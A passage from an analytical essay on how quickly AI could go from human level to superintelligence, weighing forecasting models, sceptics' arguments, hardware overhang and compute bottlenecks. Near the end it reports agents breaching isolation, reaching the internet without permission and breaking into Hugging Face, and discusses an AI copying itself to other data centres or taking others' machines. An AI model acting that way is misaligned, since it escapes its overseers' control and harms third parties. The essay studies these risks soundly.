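He barely changed the one-year figure but added 17 points to the three-year one, so more than a quarter of his 60% comes from outside the model. His main reasons for the increase were that AI would also speed up chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy, which the model doesn't cover, and that researchers might turn to work that needs less computing power. None of his adjustments doubled or halved a figure, as one would expect from someone who takes the model seriously but doesn't fully believe it.

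An automated coder can appear before human-level AI, since a system might replace every programmer and still be bad at running a laboratory. In that case, the transition from human-level to superhuman AI is only the later part of the period Lifland was estimating, so it takes less than three years whenever the whole period does. His view therefore implies at least a 60% chance of a transition within three years, provided that his superintelligence is at least as capable as the AI that marks the end of the transition. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave a 10% chance for two years, even with a later starting point.

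### When the arrival date changes

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder earlier. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An earlier arrival doesn't by itself change the time from the automated coder to superintelligence.

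But the two are linked in the model. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the first model's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. This is because an input that helps AI with research before full automation usually also helps it afterwards. Eth and Davidson expect the same link for a different reason. They argue that r must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits, so the sooner AI can do all AI research, the more likely r is to still be above 1.

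Altman's argument about the hardware overhang implies the opposite, and Kokotajlo has some sympathy with it. Kokotajlo doubts his own model's link between early arrival and fast takeoff. If human-level AI arrives late, vast amounts of computing power will already be in place, and the first methods to reach human level might use it very inefficiently. All of these effects could be real, and no one has measured which is strongest.

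### Objections to the models

The AI Futures Model predicts when coding will be fully automated by extrapolating the task-length benchmark of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note on a competing model, objects that the prediction depends too much on one input, which sets whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last. Changing this input could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that task length is too poorly defined to settle the input, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research would be more reliable.

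Kokotajlo had already said that he was nervous about relying on METR's trend and would rather extrapolate the speedup in coding if he had the data. By August 2026 the forecasters were using estimates of that speedup. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated how much faster AI made their coding, and assumes that coding will be fully automatic when the speedup reaches 20-fold. The surveys suggested that the gain from AI was doubling every three and a half months. Kokotajlo made a judgement to use five months instead, partly because two colleagues he respects thought progress felt slower.

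METR's note criticizes predicted arrival dates. According to the note, the simpler model doesn't cover the time between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, but the AI Futures Model does. The criticism doesn't show that the estimates of that later period are wrong, though one would expect a model that predicts the arrival of automated coding poorly to predict what follows at least as poorly.

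A second objection is the time needed to train each new AI system. If every generation needed two months, the ten doublings in the worked example could not accelerate for long. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can finish in a third of the time and still use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into

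2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months.

At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Davidson separately estimated that training would make the step from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long. If he is right, training time rules out a step of hours or days but not one of a few years. The reply assumes that AI can keep finding ways to shorten training while also improving itself, but every gain used to shorten training leaves less for improving ability.

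Critics have also questioned how the models treat the limits of software. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) rely mainly on efficiency trends to judge whether progress would accelerate, but they also have to guess how far it could go before it stopped. They interviewed people about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain and asked reviewers to check the results. When readers objected that the range was too narrow, one of the two agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in their Monte Carlo runs, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

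The concession affects the size of an explosion more than the chance of one. When r is well above 1, the first few doublings take most of the time, so room for another twenty would make the outcome far more extreme but delay it very little. A wider range would also include limits not far above human level, though Eth and Davidson think those unlikely. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession, while developers were already using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest AI systems. If the brain's figure is about right, an AI that needed 10²⁶ operations to reach human level could become a hundred times more efficient in training, which is between six and seven doublings, before it learned with as few operations as a person does. Nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible design.

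A more basic worry is that the growth equation itself may be wrong. It fits the history of several technologies, but human researchers developed all of them, usually with growing budgets. Eth and Davidson accept that some other relationship might describe AI research better and that this could overturn their analysis, but they find the main alternatives less plausible. Ten thousand Monte Carlo runs can't measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same equation. They show only how uncertain the answer is if that equation is right.

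The AI Futures Project's corrections suggest that this kind of error can be large. Its first model of when AI would automate coding left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a programming mistake that exaggerated how much AI was helping. The new model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, and the forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. Lifland had already allowed for unknown mistakes by giving 2030 as his own median for the superhuman coder, when the old model's median was December 2028.

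The forecasters are even less certain about takeoff. Kokotajlo considers their model of an intelligence explosion the best that exists, but he trusts it less for the speed of takeoff than for arrival dates. He didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speed to appear during 2026. He thinks arguments about how to model the period matter more now than better values for the inputs. He estimated his own distribution by eye, starting with the model's output and moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

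Finally, these models mostly track how good AI is at AI research, not at intellectual work in general. The AI Futures Project converts one into the other with what it calls a very rough translation. This isn't a problem on Byrnes's view, because he expects the two to arrive together. But if AI became brilliant at designing other AIs while remaining ordinary at chemistry or negotiation, the models could predict every doubling correctly and still put the end of the transition too early.

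## The view that five years is too short

The growth models assume that AI could add research effort faster than the research gets harder. Michael Littman, who gave a human-level AI a 1% chance of becoming superhuman within five years, expected the need for experiments to slow its progress. Other sceptics think that good ideas will become too hard to find, or that nothing far above human ability is possible. Some think "superhuman intelligence" is too vague to have a probability, which would rule out a low estimate as well as a high one.

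### Experiments take time

Littman had worked in AI for almost 25 years when Kruel interviewed him, mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He told Kruel that he didn't think intelligence could be "turbocharged by introspection, even superhuman introspection", because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He said a model of the world is excellent for proposing solutions but not good enough for evaluating them. An AI that spent a few days studying its own code would therefore get almost nowhere. He gave five years a slightly higher probability than days because it would at least be "enough for some experimentation".

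Littman added arguments based on physical and mathematical limits in his op-ed *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* (2015). Faster computers need factories as well as clever designs, production costs rise with each generation of chips, and quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. He also argued that most of the problems we associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete", which means nobody knows a way to solve them that stays fast as they get bigger. People get by with a "cartoonish" mental model of the world, which is quick to use but inaccurate. He concluded that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than events actually happen.

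This argument is weaker than the one about experiments, because people face the same hard problems as computers do, and an AI could become superhuman just by having better approximations than ours. Computers can't simulate every molecule of air, but they still forecast tomorrow's weather much better than a person looking at the sky. He is also wrong to give factoring large numbers as an example of an NP-complete problem, since nobody has shown that it is one.

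Jeff Kaufman, who was interviewing researchers about the risk from superintelligence, reported Littman's later views in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). Littman thought that people would probably build human-level AI eventually, but that it was many breakthroughs away. He didn't believe that the main existing techniques, deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, could get there without new ideas. In a follow-up email, he said it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity, like energy or gravity, that one can extrapolate. He argued that we don't know whether more computation will bring much more of whatever makes intelligence powerful.

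Littman's doubts about those two techniques look less convincing now, because the systems that produced the mathematical proofs and large programs Genewein and colleagues describe rely heavily on them. In the interview, he gave a reason to expect slow progress, but in the 2017 email he mainly said that nobody understands intelligence well enough to extrapolate. That is a reason to avoid confident estimates, including his own 1%.

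How much experiments would slow an AI down depends on the kind of experiments it needs. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the pace of AI development, compares Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Waymo's cars had been in development for about 20 years when the essay appeared, but they still weren't available on freeways or in snow because each stage needed careful field trials. AlphaZero only had to play against itself, and it became better at chess than any human in three hours.

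AI researchers can quickly test whether a new training method works by trying it on a computer, but it may take much longer to find out whether the resulting AI gives good advice to hospitals. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss two reasons for the delay: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still makes mistakes.

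If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, five years is long enough for 260 week-long experiments but only ten six-month ones. Copies of an AI could run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would make each round more informative, but they would still have to wait for one round to finish before planning the next. Littman's 1% would be reasonable if almost every route to superhuman AI needed a long series of slow experiments, but he never showed that almost every route does.

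One reader of the interview replied that some engineering problems are limited by computing power, and gave protein folding as an example. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

### Why laboratories haven't exploded

William Uther asked Kruel whether a research laboratory of 50 people is more intelligent than a human. If it isn't, Uther wasn't sure that AI would ever be much more intelligent than a human either. If it is, he wondered why there hasn't been a "research lab singularity", in which laboratories design better laboratories, leading to a runaway increase in intelligence. He added that perhaps we are in the middle of one.

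His question shows that being cleverer than one person isn't enough to start an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects one has to explain what an AI could do that a laboratory can't. The best answer is that people can copy an AI and run it faster. When Kruel asked J. Storrs Hall how hard it would be to improve on a human-level AI, Hall suggested making 20,000 copies and organising them like Google or Apple, and said the difficulty was "economic, not technical".

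A laboratory can't copy its best researcher or make her think ten times as fast. It can hire from another laboratory, but that doesn't increase the total number of researchers, and a new one takes about 25 years to grow up and train. If 50 AIs find a way to halve the computing power an AI needs, the same computers can run 100 of them, whereas the same discovery by 50 people doesn't increase their number.

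Copying doesn't address all of Uther's objections. He accepted that machines smarter than humans would make progress faster than we do, but not that they would be "massively faster" in the short term. His example was social skill, which even an infinitely powerful computer would have to learn by interacting with people. It could talk to everyone on Earth at once, but some of this learning has to happen in sequence, and it would have to wait five years to find out whether its advice had improved a marriage over that time.

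Uther also pointed out that the existence of humans proves only that *human-level* intelligence is possible. We might already be close to the best possible problem solvers for the resources we use, so there may be nothing massively better to build. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, considers the similar possibility that intelligence has an upper limit.

One reply is that humans are probably only just clever enough to build a technological civilisation. If our ancestors had been clever enough much earlier, they would have built one then. This argument gives some reason to think that intelligence far above ours is possible, but not that an AI could reach it quickly. Uther's own qualification, "given the resources", suggests another reply. An AI that used its resources no better than a brain does could still have a thousand times as much computing power. It's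 much less clear whether that would give it better ideas or just more of the ordinary kind.

### Thorstad's argument about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes that AI would then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

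He gives a low probability to growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, before looking at any evidence about AI, because such growth is so unusual. In 1960, a famous model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating, but the population is now a little over eight billion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that every recursive process in the Earth's history so far has reached some limit, though it allows that AI could be the first exception.

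Thorstad's main premise is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by putting far more people and money into it. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, he argues, because easy ideas would still be scarce.

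Bottlenecks add to the difficulty. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware needs minerals, factories and energy, and a delay in any of these can hold up the rest. Thorstad also points to physical limits, noting that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

Thorstad's last premise is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result.

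He then uses these premises against two arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom suggests that computing systems doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean they became easier to improve as they got better. But the effort that went into chips rose enormously over that period.

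### How much the growth argument rules out

Diminishing returns don't necessarily make progress slow down, since the growth equation already includes them and still allows progress to accelerate. Thorstad's own figures for semiconductors show how this can happen. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold fall in productivity means that effort had to rise about 18-fold to keep up that pace, which is log₂ 18, or about 4.2 doublings. The returns to research were therefore

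r ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

Chips became much harder to improve, but each doubling of research effort still went with about five doublings in the number of transistors, an r of about 5. Progress would have accelerated if research effort had doubled every time the number of transistors did, but research effort couldn't grow that fast because people were doing the research. AI software may well have a much lower r than chips did, but we can't tell whether it is above or below 1 just from the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

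A strict limit on how far AI can improve doesn't necessarily mean that the improvement will be slow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh describes an AI whose gains halve with each generation, so that its intelligence never more than doubles. If each generation took two months, the AI would make 97% of its total gain in the first ten months.

A five-year window also affects the bottleneck argument. The table shows the maximum research speedup if AI did part of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before.

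| Share of the work AI speeds up | Greatest speedup | Years of ordinary progress in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 |
| 90% | 10 times | 50 |
| 99% | 100 times | 500 |

If human researchers would need 30 years to get from human-level to superhuman AI without AI's help, five years could be enough in the second row but not in the first. A process that gets only ten times faster, as in Thorstad's example, could therefore easily allow a rapid transition. Factories needn't slow progress if AI improves through better software alone, as Eth and Davidson think it could, but experiments would still take time and computing power.

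Linear gains can be enough too, depending on the scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how well one player will do against another. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. A program that gained the same number of rating points every year could therefore go from matching the world champion to being almost unbeatable. Few tasks can be measured as clearly as chess, but the example shows that Thorstad's linear trends are compatible with AI becoming far better than people.

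Thorstad's paper also doesn't deal directly with the five-year window. He points out that intelligence would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years, which is too slow for the explosion he has in mind. But Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes five years without any acceleration. This shows that a rapid transition need not involve the kind of growth Thorstad argues against, though it doesn't establish that the AI would be superhuman, because efficiency isn't the same as intelligence.

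In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that some people now respond to his paper by defending a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI improves without accelerating and needn't become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He said this was an entirely different claim that needed a separate discussion. That seems right, but it means someone could accept his whole paper and still think a five-year transition fairly likely.

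### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, wrote the best-known recent statement of the sceptical view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In it, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being anything like a separate, superintelligent species. Most of their argument is about adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they separate four stages, each with its own delays: developers build a model, somebody turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models first came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

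Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This part of their argument gives no reason to expect a slow transition, because the transition ends when AI is *capable* of superhuman work, even if hospitals and courts take another 20 years to use it. Slow adoption would matter only under an economic definition like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

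Some of their claims do concern ability. They don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because building powerful AI, like deploying it, has external bottlenecks that a better design can't remove. This is close to Littman's argument about experiments and Thorstad's about bottlenecks, so it also depends on how slow the slowest steps are. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suspect that good forecasting teams are already close to the best accuracy the available data allow. But even if they are right about both tasks, AI could still become far better than us at nearly everything else.

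Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people on the African savanna perfect forecasters. They replied that he had misunderstood them, since by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. On this definition, AI might never become superhuman, however fast it improved, because a person who can use the best AI can hand the task over to it and so should do at least as well as the AI alone. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their human experts only the technology of 2010.

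Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on any of this. They admit in a footnote to their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved, though they thought at the time that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. So the framework describes what to expect if there is no discontinuity, and can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

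### Impossible, slow or ill-defined

Asking about a longer window is a good way to find out whether a sceptic thinks superhuman AI is impossible or just slow to arrive. Someone who thinks it is impossible should give zero for both five years and 500, while someone who expects slow progress may give 1% for five years and 80% for a century. Littman gives 1% because he expects progress to be slow, whereas Uther's suggestion that humans may be close to optimal is a reason to think superhuman AI is impossible. Thorstad says his reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

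Both kinds of doubt lower the probability of a rapid transition, and a forecaster can hold both. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI far above human ability is impossible, and a 10% chance of a five-year transition if it is possible. Her overall estimate should be 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. To reach Littman's 1%, she could raise the chance of impossibility to 80% and lower the other probability from 10% to 5%, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%.

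Another objection is that the question is ill-defined. Uther told Kruel that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He said machines already played chess better than any human, but no robot could clean a child's bedroom. That is a good reason to ask what "superhuman" means, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 1%. Thorstad has some sympathy with the objection but doesn't think it settles anything. In the Into AI Safety interview, he credits Chalmers with the best reply, which is to replace "intelligence" with something measurable, such as performance on a hundred different reasoning tests, and ask how quickly that will rise.

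A sceptic who dislikes the word "superhuman" can also give a separate estimate for each meaning. She might give a five-year transition a 60% chance if the word means doing ordinary research ten times as fast as people, and 5% if it means having far better ideas than the best scientists. If she can't tell which meaning the questioner intends and thinks them equally likely, her overall estimate should be the average, 32.5%. If she thinks neither meaning makes sense, she should decline to give a number, and nobody should record her answer as zero.

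## What the estimates assume about hardware and internet access

After defining "superhuman", a forecaster still has to decide what hardware the first human-level AI runs on and what it can access. Kruel's wording specified the AI's speed of thought and gave it an internet connection, but didn't mention how much computing power it could use. Demski's estimate of the chance of a transition within five years rose from near zero to 90% when he assumed that the AI would get more computing power. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore give very different answers because of different unstated assumptions about hardware.

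### When the AI starts

Hall told Kruel that the chance of a rapid step to superhuman AI depended entirely on the price of computing. In 1970, he said, all the computers in the world might just have been enough to run one human-equivalent program, and the work of becoming superhuman would have been far beyond that program. In 2050 the same step would probably be "trivial", because computing would be extremely cheap and anyone could download the necessary algorithms and knowledge.

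Carrier made a similar argument with numbers.

| When human-level AI starts | Hours | Days | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day after the interview | Near 0 | Near 0 | 33% or more |
| Fifty years later | Not given | 90% or more | 90% or more (implied) |
| With the technology of about 2500 | 90% or more | 90% or more (implied) | 90% or more (implied) |

An AI that started the next day would have to wait while people made new circuits, extended its mainframe, supplied the power and fixed the bugs. Carrier supposed that fifty years later cheap automation could do all this in a single room, using only the electricity the room already had.

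Hall and Carrier both use the date to represent several conditions at once. Hall's AI of 2050 has better software to start from as well as cheaper computers, and Carrier's later AI has an automated workshop. Someone who expects cheap computing but slow factories can't use either estimate.

However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $250,000 in 2032 and a little under $1,000 in 2036. A developer who could run one copy of a human-level AI could run about a million copies on the same budget ten years later. They add that more advanced AI may need much more computing power, which would cancel some of the gain.

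### How many copies the hardware could run

To measure the hardware overhang, divide the computing power that already exists by the amount that one copy of the first human-level AI uses. If one copy running at human speed needs 0.1% of a large data centre in 2026, the developer can run

1 / 0.001 = 1,000 copies

on the day the first one works, without buying a single new chip.

| Share of the data centre one copy needs | Copies | Work done in a week |
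|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 week |
| 1% | 100 | About 2 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 19 years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | About 1,900 years |

The top row is like Hall's 1970 example, but with one data centre instead of all the world's computers. The last column shows the total hours of work, and progress would speed up by less than the increase in hours. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes it about 32 times as fast.

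Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the number of copies for an actual company. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The company could therefore run the equivalent of

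10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands.

This method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, in which Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found that OpenAI could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only for the narrow set of tasks AI could already do. Chan and colleagues extend it to AI that can do expert research, and assume such AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. If it needed a thousand times as much computing power for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, and at a million times as much, to 20, fewer than in Uther's laboratory. The company would also have to take the chips from its paying customers.

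The size of the overhang depends mostly on how much computing power the first human-level AI needs to run, which nobody knows. Its effect also depends on what the chips were being used for before. If millions of slightly weaker AIs were already doing research on them, replacing those with human-level ones would be a smaller change than the number of copies suggests.

### What an internet connection supplies

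Kruel's AI had a connection of 100 gigabits a second. A byte is eight bits, so this is 12.5 gigabytes a second, and in an hour it carries

12.5 × 3,600 = 45,000 gigabytes, or 45 terabytes.

If a 100,000-word book takes up a megabyte, the AI could download 45 million books an hour. But Kruel also specified that the AI ran at human-level speed. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one such book, so the connection would deliver text about 300 million times as fast as the AI could read it. Carrier pointed out that an AI that thought ten times as fast could learn ten times as fast, until the connection became the limit. He left that calculation to a computer scientist, but for text, a tenfold speedup would be far below the limit.

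More reading doesn't necessarily make a mind more capable. Uther joked that he had been online for years without becoming superhuman. Carrier argued that an AI that had learned everything a human design team knows would be no smarter than the team. To get smarter, it would have to redesign its software or circuits and test the result. In the interview that Kruel posted as XiXiDu, Demski described intelligence as a combination of processing power and knowledge. He expected knowledge to "keep pouring in" through the connection but processing power to run short, and he didn't think self-modification could help with that. Present-day AI has less to gain from reading than Kruel's AI did, since developers have already trained it on a great deal of the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of new internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after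 2028.

An internet connection also gives the AI access to other computers, which could supply the processing power that Demski thought would run out. He wrote that an AI at human level on a single machine could be much more intelligent with even a small fraction of the world's computing power. Kruel's bandwidth matters only for this use. If the AI's program took up two terabytes, it could send a copy of itself to another data centre in under three minutes, whereas a household connection of 100 megabits a second would need almost two days. That difference could decide whether a transition takes hours, but it hardly affects an estimate for five years.

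Finally, the AI can use the internet to reach people and laboratories. It can order a protein, hire a technician or ask a thousand volunteers to try something. A faster connection saves no time here, because the messages are tiny and the AI still has to wait for the results. Hall thought that most scientific research consisted of experiments and data gathering, which depend more on resources than on cleverness. If Littman is right that AI must learn by experiment, this access is the most important part of the connection, but Kruel left it unspecified in the question.

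### Combining the conditions

Someone who doesn't know which resources the AI will have can estimate each case separately and then average the results, giving more weight to the likelier cases. This is the law of total probability:

P(T ≤ 5 years | H) = Σ P(case | H) × P(T ≤ 5 years | H and case)

The figures in the next table are invented. Farah and Goran agree on how likely a five-year transition is in each case, but they disagree on which case is likely.

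| What the AI has | Chance of a transition within five years | Farah's chance of this case | Goran's chance of this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra hardware, no laboratories | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Laboratories only | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra hardware only | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Both | 70% | 50% | 5% |

Farah's overall estimate is

0.10 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 48%,

and the same calculation gives Goran about 13%. Anyone who saw only these two totals would probably conclude that Goran doubts the power of self-improving AI. In fact he agrees with Farah about that and merely expects the AI to have fewer resources.

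The gap widens if each of them gives an estimate for only the most likely case, rather than an average over all the cases, and doesn't mention the rest. Farah then says 70% and Goran says 2%, so her odds are 114 times his. Arguing about whether ideas get harder to find wouldn't bring their estimates closer, because they already agree on that.

Demski's interview contains the figures for a real calculation of this kind. In a separate answer, about the risk of human extinction, he listed several conditions for disaster, and one was that the AI works out how to use spare computing power on the internet. He put that at 0.9 for an autonomous AI that nobody had socialised. If his 90% applies whenever the AI gets the extra power, and his "very near zero" applies otherwise, his overall estimate for such an AI is

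0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81%.

He called the 0.9 very rough, and finding some spare computers doesn't mean finding enough of them. Still, he probably meant his main answer as a forecast for an AI confined to its original hardware, not as a forecast of what would actually happen.

Carrier's near-zero estimate for a transition within days also applies to only one case. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080. A straight line between these points gives a 72% chance by about 2062, fifty years after the interviews, and leaves 28% for later. If human-level AI eventually arrives, and his 90% estimate for a transition within days holds for every start after 2062, the overall chance of such a transition is at least 0.28 × 0.90, or about 25%.

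### Conditions that matter less now

In 2011 a reader could picture the first human-level AI running on a university's only supercomputer, a rented server or a desktop machine with no internet connection. Today the most capable AI runs in large data centres, and developers routinely let it search the web and use other software. Asking for an estimate "given human-level AI with a fast internet connection" is now nearly the same as asking for one "given human-level AI", because such an AI would almost certainly have that connection.

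Developers still isolate some systems, but isolation can fail. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave security tests to roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, each supposedly cut off from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forecaster who assumes that an AI will have no internet access should ask how long it would stay offline.

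The present situation is closer to Demski's 90% case than to his near-zero one, but it differs because he was imagining an AI that gained processing power. An AI that already fills its developer's data centres can gain more only by becoming more efficient, taking over someone else's machines or waiting for new ones. The cases now differ in whether a very large number of AI researchers could keep making progress on unchanged hardware.

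### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, because most ideas for improving AI have to be tested. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A haulage firm with ten lorries, for example, gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. Inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a careful researcher learns as much from one well-chosen experiment as a careless one does from five.

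The usual measure of how easily computing power can replace researchers is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, firms use them in a fixed ratio whatever they cost.

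When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how much extra researchers can achieve with the same chips. In the standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

K is computing power and L is research labour, both scaled to equal 1 today. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and F approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

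| σ | ρ | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Very large and negative | None |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.89 | −0.12 | About 325 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or positive | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Five years at that pace would still bring 150 years of ordinary progress. But research speed approaches that limit slowly as labour increases. A thousand times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast.

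The same article quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) then tried to make one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they examined how much more of it the firms used per employee in response.

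Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. But this calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year, even though the firms' best models kept growing. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test needs more computing power as those models grow. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run with it, and found σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

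The two results have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. If the inputs are substitutes, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the growth models. If they are complements, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

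### Which estimate to believe

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two estimates. They had better data for raw computing power. But if that were the right measure, accounting for the size of the firms' models shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

Neither number is very reliable. The firms don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the firms used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run is therefore constant in their data, which makes it hard to learn how firms trade researchers against experiments. They acknowledge that the −0.10 could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

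The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That would mean research used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. The two sources may define research differently, and an error of the same size in every year wouldn't affect σ. But when estimates of the 2024 ratio differ by a factor of 27, it's hard to be sure that the ratio stayed the same for ten years.

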